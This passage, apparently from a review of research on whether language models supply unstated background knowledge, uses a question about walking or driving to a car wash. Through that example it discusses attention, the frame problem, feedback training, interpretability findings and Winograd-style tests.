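Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose a model has processed the car wash question and is about to answer. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only three words matter and that d is 4. The last column shows what the weights would be if the asker had written "my dirty car" instead.

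| Word | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Weight with "dirty" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meters | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.399 |
| wash | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.147 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| dirty | 4 | 2 | – | 0.399 |

Let each value be a single number, −1 for "meters", which favors walking, and +1 for the other words, which favor driving. The original question gives −0.665 + 0.245 + 0.090 = −0.33, so the model leans toward walking. Adding "dirty" changes the result to +0.20, so the model leans toward driving. The dot product for "meters" stays the same, but the word has less influence because "dirty" now takes a share of the total weight.

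These numbers are invented. A real model performs many such calculations side by side in each of dozens of layers, and no value simply stands for driving. But each word's influence does depend on the other words present. Grindrod argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that this design can give us a new theory of how context relates to meaning.

Attention only moves information between words in the text. The text doesn't state that the car has to come along, so that fact must come from the weights the model learned in training. Attention can explain how "wash" changes the way the model processes "walk", but it can't by itself explain how the car's location affects the answer.

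### Whether this answers the older arguments

In the basic design, the model compares each token with itself and every earlier token. A text of n tokens therefore takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for each attention calculation, which is 210 for 20 tokens and 820 for 40. This number depends on the length of the text, not on how many facts the model has learned.

Dennett's robots ran out of time because they considered implications one by one. A transformer has no list of facts to go through. It processes the numbers that reflect wall colors and bombs in the same multiplications, and the calculation ends after the last layer. Transformers also seem to avoid the regress of contexts, because nobody wrote them a rule for when distance matters, which would have required another rule for when to apply it.

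Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each token still takes a bounded amount of computation, but the number of tokens is no longer fixed, so Fodor's question of when to stop thinking applies again. In practice, the model stops when it predicts that the answer is complete or when it reaches a limit its developers set.

But Fodor's reply about limited searches applies here too, since a calculation can finish on time with the wrong result. Softmax produces weights that add up to 1 whatever the scores are, and the model in the example needed no extra time to favor walking. Bounded computation keeps the selection fast, but whether the selection is right depends on the numbers the model learned, and therefore on the training text.

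*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on why models make wrong selections. Some studies attribute the errors to attention spreading too thinly in complex tasks, others to next-token prediction favoring familiar patterns over reasoning. The survey also reports that models often stick to a learned pattern after the context has changed, which describes the recommendation to walk quite well. However, a survey of failures cannot show how common they are, and much of this research used models that are now old.

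### What is too obvious to write down

People tend to write about what is unusual and leave out what everybody knows. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this "reporting bias" in a 2013 paper. In the web text they examined, "murdered" occurred several times as often as "blinked," so a program that used word counts to estimate how often things happen would rank murder above blinking.

In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested whether the pretrained models of the time overcame reporting bias. The models could generalize as well as count, which helped them estimate how plausible common but seldom mentioned things were. But they also overestimated how plausible very rare things were, which made the bias in the text worse.

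Reporting bias is less of a problem for a model that predicts text than for a program that collects statements, because an obvious fact can affect the wording of a story without appearing in it. But a model can learn the fact this way only if people write about situations where it matters. People seldom write about whether to walk to a car wash, so reporting bias may help explain why the chatbots got such an easy question wrong. Checking this would require searching their training text.

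### Patterns of use and the needs of living things

*Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* (Durt, Froese and Fuchs, 2023) argues that people's thinking shapes familiar phrases and sequences, which then guide and limit what people think and say next. People do not usually have a finished thought before they put it into words. Since they make sense of things partly through these patterns, a model can pick up some of that sense by learning the patterns. It cannot pick up all of it, because writing is only one use of language, and a text does not include the surroundings in which people use language.

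Dreyfus wrote in 2007 that the real problem had always been knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation, not storing millions of them. Durt and colleagues reply that language models seem to know this in many situations, though not all, in a practical sense of "knowing." They think the old arguments wrongly assumed that only something with understanding could produce sensible text, but they do not conclude that the models understand anything.

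Durt and colleagues add that readers fill in missing context. This may explain why a vague or conventional answer can seem thoughtful. It doesn't explain why a model correctly answers "drive" when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, since the car has to be there however generously the reader interprets the answer. Their more useful point here is that statistical training favors common associations. They therefore expect clichés, and "it's close, so walk" is one. The weakness of their account is that it fits both successes and failures and doesn't specify beforehand which patterns will be enough.

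*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can fully capture how living things pick out what is relevant. It distinguishes a "small world," where somebody has already defined the problem, from the "large world" that organisms live in. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in a large world, and the things that matter on different occasions have no property in common. Rules of thumb can shorten a search, but only once the kind of problem is known. If a program has to search for that too, the new search needs its own limits, and so on without end.

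This resembles Dreyfus's regress, and Jaeger and colleagues apply it to machine learning too. They say that people supply the frame indirectly even when nobody writes explicit rules. For a language model, this could include choosing the training text, the vocabulary and the loss function. Organisms avoid the regress because having to keep themselves alive gives them goals of their own, and a system without goals has no basis for finding one thing more relevant than another.

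The conclusion Jaeger and colleagues reach is weaker than it may sound. They allow that an algorithm can partly imitate the process of picking out what is relevant, so a correct answer from a chatbot would not refute them. Their conclusion also does not imply that a program must fail at ordinary requests, because people also miss relevant things. A request also comes with the asker's goal. The model needs to recognize that somebody wants a clean car, but it may not need to want one itself. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that recognizing a purpose already requires a sense of what matters to living things, which again raises the question of whether text can convey that sense.

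A review on a personal blog objects that *Naturalizing relevance realization* considers only classical notions of computation, and looks for a way to solve the problem with less conventional ones. This defends computation in general but does little to defend present language models, which run on ordinary computers.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) finds a "prediction frame problem" in trained models: their architecture fixes which symbols they can process, and they cannot keep learning as people find new uses for words. This is a fair description of a model whose weights are fixed after training. But such a model can still use a new fact or an invented word if the request supplies it, so it is an overstatement to call the model limited to its original data.

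More optimistic writers think that learning from enough text removes the problem. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, wrote in 2022 that for such systems "statistics do amount to understanding." The best argument for this view is that a network has no separately stored facts to search. But it can still respond to the wrong feature of a request. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the wider dispute over whether models have humanlike abilities or only match shallow patterns to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. Better models alone may therefore not settle the dispute.

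### A small workspace inside Claude

The optimists' case would be stronger if researchers could see a model selecting the information it needs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that, on average over a thousand passages, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They used these directions to list the words a model was ready to use at a given moment, including words it never produced.

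In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set to the shared workspace in Baars's theory, which Shanahan and Baars had applied to the frame problem. The two are only partly alike, because a transformer has no clearly separate processes that compete for access to the workspace.

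The workspace can contain something the text does not state. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is," the model had "spider" active before it answered 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant," the answer changed to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases on a set of 50 two-step questions.

The task also affects what enters the workspace. The researchers gave the model passages with lines of a certain width. When the model simply continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right place, so it must have been using the width. But no numbers appeared in the workspace. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how many characters a line had, and even more appeared when they asked only for the first letter of that number. In one passage, they replaced the active numbers in the forties with numbers in the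 sixties. The stated count changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the line breaks did not move.

This is evidence of selection, because the same text made different information available for reasoning depending on the question, and nobody had written a rule for it. The workspace was already present in a version of the model that had only been pretrained, so training on text prediction is enough to produce it.

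Some of the workspace's contents look rather like Schutz's types. After the single word "shark" in a list, related words that the list had not mentioned, such as "whale" and "ocean", became active. After several animals, most of the active words were animals, including some that came later in the list. When the list switched to colors, the animal words soon disappeared from the workspace.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten most active directions at each position. The model still wrote fluently and did well on multiple-choice questions, but at the strongest setting its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. In ordinary text, some of its predictions stayed plausible but no longer reflected the context. Chatbots that answer "walk" to the car wash question give a similarly generic answer, suitable for most trips of 50 meters, but they may fail for a different reason.

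Concepts can also enter the workspace when they should not. Telling the model to ignore a concept while it copied a sentence made the concept more active than not mentioning it, and simply mentioning a concept could activate it almost as much as telling the model to concentrate on it. If the same happens with "50 meters," the distance could enter the workspace just because the asker mentioned it.

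In another experiment, the researchers blended the inputs for two country names. Activity in the model's early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it usually settled near one country or the other, even when the two were blended equally. So the model can settle on an interpretation that the input does not favor.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found what causes a concept to enter the workspace, which is the part of the process at issue in the relevance problem. Their questions also describe the missing concept fairly directly, as "the animal that spins webs" describes a spider, whereas no phrase in the car wash question describes where the car is. Their method also yields a list of separate words. If "car," "home" and "wash" were all active, a researcher could not tell from the list whether the model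 represented the car as being at home or at the car wash.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. The company invited outside comments, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory behind the comparison. Their questions led to some of the later findings, so they were not entirely independent of the project.

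The workspace may explain why the hidden constraints that Li, Krishnan and Padman detected in GPT-OSS-20B hardly affected its answers. The constraints may have been present in the model's activity without entering anything like a workspace, as the line width was when Claude continued a passage. This is only a guess, since the two groups studied different models by different methods. Researchers could test it by applying Gurnee and colleagues' method to requests with hidden constraints and checking whether the constraint becomes active before right answers but not before wrong ones.

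## What training on human feedback adds, 2022 to 2026

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may not answer a request. Given the car wash question, it might add a second question, as if continuing a quiz. Developers use feedback training to get answers that suit the person asking, and this training also gives the model another possible source of background.

### From example answers to a reward

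OpenAI used the procedure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe in detail. They started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors. Training had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
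2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model.
3. The model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a training program adjusted the model to earn higher scores.

Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt intended and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The instructions for the final evaluation, which differed somewhat from those used in training, list "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as one sign of a helpful answer. Another is not assuming extra context, apart from facts about the world. For instance, if a user wants a polite reply to an email, the model should not make up that the user is free next weekend.

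Neither of these two instructions clearly covers the car wash question. Answering it takes a fact about the world, that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean, and an assumption about the asker, that their car is still at home. A contractor has to recognize that the assumption is safe, and the instructions can't list every safe assumption.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor might misread what the user intended. The contractors judged prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers, whom they would never meet, which put them at the most anonymous end of Schutz's scale. Schutz's assumption that standpoints are interchangeable had to hold between them and the users. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, over 40% were Filipino or Bangladeshi and 17% were American.

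The contractors agreed with one another fairly well, 72.6% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of the contractors, the models predicted the remaining contractors' preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. So most of what a reward model learned was common to the group. This is less surprising because OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers.

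Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the training gave raters what they wanted, but it can't reveal background that the raters overlooked, because the same kind of rater judged the answers.

Many developers have since simplified the procedure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's original probabilities. Developers also often use another language model as the judge, which is cheaper than paying people. The training then passes on whatever background the judging model uses.

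### The car wash question in numbers

The usual way to turn comparisons into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For a request x and answers y₁ and y₂, with r for the reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Suppose 70% of raters prefer "drive" to "walk," about the same share as in the Rapidata survey. The reward for "drive" must then exceed the reward for "walk" by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

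A training program that simply maximized reward could push the model toward strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. A number β sets its strength. If training reached the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the new probability of an answer would be:

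π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from this formula, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents it as the method's starting point.

Take a model that begins by answering "drive" 10% of the time and "walk" the other 90%. The odds of "drive" are 1 to 9. With β at 0.5, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.85/0.5), about 5.4, which raises "drive" to 38%. A weaker penalty allows a much larger change:

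| Raters who prefer "drive" | Reward gap | "Drive" after training, β = 0.5 | "Drive" after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.85 | 38% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 2% | under 0.01% |

In the last row, most raters have missed the point, and training makes a bad model worse. Training gets the facts about cars only from the raters, so on a question like this it can convey only the background they notice. It also exaggerates their preference. With the weaker penalty, the trained model gives the answer preferred by 70% of raters almost every time, and its answers don't show that the other 30% disagreed.

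Raters may do better than people who answer the question unaided, because judging an answer is often easier than thinking of it. If one of the answers reads "Drive, because the car has to be there," it reminds the rater of the hidden constraint, much as Jo's follow-up question reminded the model.

But the model has to produce the good answer before anyone can prefer it. If it gives that answer 10% of the time, only 18% of randomly drawn pairs contain one "drive" and one "walk," and at 1%, about 2% do. Ranking more answers at once helps, since at 10% a set of nine would contain both about 61% of the time. The formula has the same limitation because it multiplies the original probability, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. The contractors' own example answers help because a person can write an answer that the model would almost never give.

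The comparisons don't record the raters' reasons, so a reward model could also fit the car wash ratings by rewarding "drive" whenever "car wash" appears. It would then encourage over-activation in the request about the gift card. To prevent this, someone would have to think of including the gift card request, and raters would have to judge both versions.

### Implied meaning before and after tuning

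The arithmetic shows a possible effect of feedback. To measure the actual effect, researchers have tested how well models understand remarks that imply more than they state, both before and after tuning. For example, someone asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" might reply, "I wore gloves." The reply means no, but understanding it requires knowing that gloves prevent fingerprints.

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, collected 600 such exchanges from an existing dataset. They added "which means no" or "which means yes" to each one and checked which version had the higher probability under a model. For the newest OpenAI models, whose probabilities were not available, they asked for a yes or no answer instead. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and people averaged 86.2%.

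Without worked examples in the prompt, purely pretrained models scored between 51% and 61%, with GPT-3 at 57.7%. OpenAI's tuned models scored between 70.6% and 81.8%. The type of tuning seemed to matter. Models tuned on standard language tasks with one fixed instruction per task did no better than the pretrained ones, but models did better if their tuning data had a separate instruction for each example. Ruis and colleagues concluded that large-scale pretraining had not yet produced this ability by itself, though they thought much larger models might acquire it.

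OpenAI had not published how it trained the models that did best, so nobody outside the company could tell from the comparison whether the gain came from example answers, human preferences or something else. GPT-3 also improved to 68.7% when the prompt included five worked examples, which suggests that the form of the task caused some of its errors.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test on newer models that had only been pretrained. The three OLMo-2 models, from the research institute AI2, scored between 70.5% and 75.5%. Even the smallest Qwen3 model they tried, well under a hundredth the size of GPT-3, reached 63.8%. These results largely overturn the earlier conclusion, because much of what had seemed to require tuning now appears without it. The models still score some way below people.

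Two things could inflate the new scores. The exchanges have been public since 2020, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them. Recent pretraining text also tends to contain many instructions and answers, so part of the tuning may in effect have moved into pretraining.

Yu and colleagues wrote a second test to see what later training still adds. In one example, a coworker asks, "Are you going to the gym?" and gets either a plain yes with an explanation or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker meant by a given reply and why someone would choose it over the other. GPT-4.1 compared the explanations with reference answers that GPT-4o had written and people had checked.

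The smaller pretrained models averaged around 6 out of 10, and the fully tuned models generally averaged 8 or more. In direct comparisons of versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the grader preferred the one trained on example answers to the pretrained one 73.1% of the time. The grader preferred the version further trained with DPO to the one trained only on example answers 80.2% of the time. In the largest OLMo-2 model, however, training on example answers made the explanations slightly worse.

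These gains are less convincing than they look, because a good explanation in this test is a tidy paragraph of the kind that tuning teaches, and the grader may have rewarded the form as well as the insight. The tuned models also learned from preference data that AI2 gathered largely by asking GPT-4o, which is closely related to the grader. Yu and colleagues compared the grader with two trained human annotators and found substantial agreement, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The models in this test were also told to explain the implied meaning, an instruction missing from the car wash question. A model that can explain an implication may still fail to act on it.

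### Preference training and checks of understanding

When the background of a request is unclear, people often check it by asking what the other person meant, asking for more detail or at least signalling that they have understood. Linguists call this grounding, and raters have little reason to reward it. A rater who sees one exchange at a time may well prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, since the question leaves the task undone.

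Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues looked for this effect in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). They took 300 conversations from tutoring, emotional support and charity fundraising, removed each of the expert's turns and had a model write a replacement from the conversation so far. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a check of this kind. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their turns and GPT-3.5 never did.

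They then trained an open model themselves, saving copies along the way. Training it to imitate example answers made no consistent difference to how well it matched the human experts' choices of when to check. With DPO, the match got steadily worse as training continued, with correlations from −0.70 to −0.89 across the three kinds of check. This may be because only 13.77% of the preferred answers in the preference dataset contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones.

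DPO made the model's checks less well placed, but not always rarer. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16%, while acknowledgments rose. Clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The preference data came from a language model's judgments, not people's. However, Shaikh and colleagues again found fewer checks and poorer agreement after preference training in other models trained on human feedback, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on that one dataset.

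A follow-up, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), studied real users' chats with OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, a third as often as the users did. The comparison is a little unfair because users and assistants have different jobs. In a third dataset, where a person played the assistant, that person also asked for clarification only 2% of the time.

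The larger contrast was that the models instead gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while the human assistants did so in 5%. A long answer that covers several interpretations can stand in for a question, but the user then has to find the part that applies. The models also seldom asked follow-up questions; users asked them almost 16 times as often.

The same researchers selected 1,740 opening requests from the chats to test whether a model asks when it should and answers directly when it can. The models they tested, up to OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time on requests that needed no question and about 2% of the time on the rest. But to decide which requests needed a question, the researchers used a program that predicted how users would react, and it did only modestly better than chance.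 Some of the supposed failures may therefore be sensible answers.

Together, the two studies provide good evidence that chatbots up to early 2025 rarely checked background they were missing, but weaker evidence that preference training was to blame. The 2025 study did not compare models before and after preference training. According to the study, models tend to simply follow instructions even without this training, probably because pretraining text contains so many instructions.

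### Raters in different circumstances

Raters can differ in who they are and what they want, as well as in how much they notice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's training data, including the rater's identity, income and purpose.

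Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from higher-income families and would rather read something else. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most students but badly hurts those who need the money.

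Suppose, for example, that 80% of the users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 3.2 units. But each comparison records only which answer a person prefers, not how much is at stake. With preferences split 80 to 20, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the answer that mentions the grant lower by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. With β at 0.5, a chatbot that used to mention the grant half the time would end up mentioning it 6% of the time.

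The outcome can be odder when there are more than two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. For example, suppose somebody asks for a lunch suggestion, and 60% of raters rank ham sandwiches first, cheese sandwiches second and salad last. The other 40% do not eat pork, and rank cheese first, salad second and ham last.

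Raters prefer ham to cheese 60% of the time and ham to salad 60% of the time, so ham averages 60%. They prefer cheese to ham 40% of the time and cheese to salad every time, so cheese averages 70% and wins. Including salad changes the winner from ham to cheese, even though no rater likes salad best.

Averaging in this way is not always a fault, since cheese may well be the better suggestion for a stranger whose diet is unknown. But it produces the same answer for everybody. The person asking is on one of the two diets, and neither appears in the reward model's data. In Schutz's terms, the model learns to serve a typical asker assembled from many raters, and it can do so very well without learning anything about the person asking.

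The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen answers, so real reward models only approximate the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accepts the result and treats it as central to understanding feedback training, but repeats a caution from earlier work that the comparison with voting is inexact. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an unlimited number of answers, and the answers it tends to write change during training.

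Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that the raters are divided by something missing from the data. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method identified the answers on which the two goals conflicted. For the lunch request, it could reveal that ham is a risky suggestion, but not what this person eats, which the model would still have to find in the conversation or ask about.

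### Written guidance

Developers have also begun to write down what raters and models should take into account. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude uses the constitution to write training examples and rank answers.

Anthropic's document distinguishes a user's immediate request from the goal behind it and from standards the user wouldn't think to mention. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it finds. The user presumably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, which would rule out Searle's man who shuts the door by chopping it out of the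 wall.

The Model Spec also tells models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording. Some of its rules are defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, the default against swearing no longer applies.

*The problem of alignment* (Hristova, Magee and Soldatic, 2024) describes the general practice of making models conform to human norms as laying a normative structure over a statistical model. That looks like a return to rules, but these rules need background to be understood. Seeing that the pirate request affects swearing requires knowing how pirates talk, and a reading is "too literal" only by comparison with what a sensible person would understand. A program like Cyc could not follow such instructions. Adding rules for when each default should not apply would only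 restart Dreyfus's regress of contexts.

The regress is a serious problem only if rules have to supply all the background. Anthropic and OpenAI are writing for models that have already learned a great deal about pirates and programmers from text. Their position is closer to that in Garfinkel's clinic study, where coders could follow written rules because they already knew how the clinic worked. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it says in its document that it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and it explains the reasons for most of what it asks.

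Such guidance can't supply the fact that a car has to be at the car wash, but it might prompt the model to use that fact. An instruction to consider the goal behind a request works somewhat like Jo's follow-up question, except that Jo's question pointed to the right goal and a general instruction leaves the model to find it. A model that searches too hard for unstated goals might also over-activate.

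## Tests of whether models notice unstated premises, 2011 to 2026

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. It tests whether a model supplies unstated background by asking questions that depend on that background without giving it away. The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared," they take it to mean the demonstrators. Neither version states that officials may refuse a permit to prevent violence, so readers must supply that knowledge.

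### Pronouns and common sense

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe Levesque's requirements for a Winograd schema in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A schema is a pair of sentences that read naturally and differ by only a word or two, but the same pronoun refers to a different thing in each. Knowing what a single word can apply to must not be enough to work out what the pronoun refers to. This rules out a pair about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. Word associations must not be enough either, which rules out a pair about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going so fast or so slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

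The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. People score about 95%. A program that always chooses the nearest noun averages 50%, the same as guessing, because it is right about only one sentence in each pair.

In the best-known schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. To work out what "it" refers to, a person relies on knowing that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. Other schemas draw on knowledge about gratitude, stacking or what blocks a view. Levesque and his colleagues thought a program could do well across such a range only if it had a good deal of common sense.

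At the only Winograd Schema contest, in 2016, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others were rule-based systems whose designers had entered only the facts needed for the published examples, and these systems did no better than chance on new ones. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first program to beat chance on the original 285 sentences scored 57.1% in 2018.

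Language models then passed the test within about a year. In May 2019, Kocijan and others scored 72.5% on 273 of the sentences with a pretrained model. In November, another group scored 90.1%, and it had also collected about 44,000 similar problems from paid online workers. Developers can use collections like this to fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on the kind of question used in the test.

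Some of the sentences contained the shortcuts that Levesque had tried to exclude. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. A program can guess that the roof is what gets repaired because people write about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. These sentences can't explain most of the models' success, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%. Yanai Elazar and others, whom Kocijan and colleagues cite, also blamed lenient scoring and the amount of knowledge that models pick up from large training sets. When Elazar's group corrected for these problems, the models' scores dropped significantly.

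Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. Two of them, Davis and Morgenstern, helped create the challenge. They admit they had assumed that a machine would need common sense to interpret a pronoun because people use it to do so. Their argument shows that a program could pass without general common sense, but not that the models of the time had none, and it is little evidence about models released since.

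A schema also makes the task easier by showing where background knowledge is needed. The question "What is too large?" identifies the relevant property, and the sentence offers only two candidates. The car wash question mentions a distance and two ways to travel, but has no similar cue to consider where the car is.

### The car wash question on 53 models

Wunderlich put that question to 53 models in February 2026, requiring each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. In the first run, 42 chose "walk." He then ran every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 were wrong every time, and the remaining 15 gave both answers. GPT-5 chose "drive" in seven runs and wrote about fuel efficiency in the other three.

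A model that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row, so ten correct runs do not show that a model is always right. The comparison with people is loose because the survey figure of 71.5% is the share of 10,000 people who chose "drive" when each answered once, whereas a model's figure measures how consistently it answers the same question. Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the models, but his list gives 46. His company, Opper, sells access to models and ran the test through its own service. His post promotes Opper's tools for adding context to requests, so the company had a commercial reason to emphasize failures that context might fix.

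Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the first run, citing the pollution caused by growing food for walkers. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later and larger model, was right in four out of ten. The smaller model may have used the fact that the car has to be at the destination, or it may simply tend to answer "drive" whatever the trip. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it includes no trip on which walking is the right choice.

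### What accuracy leaves out

Li and colleagues designed their tests around this ambiguity. They wrote each scenario in an active version, where a hidden constraint applies, and a removed version, where it doesn't. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint calls for, such as driving, in the active version, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action in the removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

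S = p_A − p_R

A program that always recommends driving has a p_A of 1 and a p_R of 1, so its selectivity is 0. A program that always recommends walking also scores 0. A program scores 1 only if it always recommends driving to get the car washed and walking to buy the gift card.

Accuracy on questions like the original one is p_A, and the program that always drives scores 100% on this measure. A fairer measure is a model's average accuracy across both versions, (1 + S)/2. The first measure exceeds the second by half the difference between the rate of over-activation, p_R, and the rate of missed constraints, 1 − p_A. GPT-5.4 was right in 92% of trials when the constraint applied and in 69% when it did not. Its average was 80.5%, so the usual test would have overstated its performance by 11.5 points.

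The Winograd Schema Challenge was protected against this problem because the tester drew sentences from both sides of each pair. Collections of puzzles like the car wash question usually lack this protection, because a puzzle is entertaining only when the obvious answer is wrong.

### Moving the car wash farther away

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They used seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can read, and calculated a score for each distance:

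s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favors walking and a negative one favors driving. The comparison case, scored the same way, was a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the hidden constraint determined a model's answer, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance.

For six of the seven models, scores for the car wash fell gradually as the distance grew, much as scores for the coffee shop did. The constraint made driving more likely at every distance, but at short distances the preference for walking outweighed this effect.

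| Model | Coffee shop: first distance favoring "drive" | Car wash: first distance favoring "drive" | Average shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | none up to 100 km | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

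In the clearest example, the constraint shifts the scores of the two GPT-OSS models by similar amounts, yet the models give opposite answers. With the car wash 10 meters away, GPT-OSS-20B scores +2.7, which makes "walk" about 15 times as probable as "drive," while GPT-OSS-120B scores −2.1, which makes "drive" about eight times as probable as "walk." The larger model preferred walking only weakly even for coffee 10 meters away, so a modest shift reversed its preference.

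Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences the decision but does not determine it. The evidence is strong for the six models that recommend walking but weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, which favors driving to the car wash at every distance. Its score falls as the distance grows, but a sensible person might also feel surer about driving 100 kilometers than 10 meters. The close match in shape between the two sets of scores is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any two scores that fall steadily with distance will tend to match.

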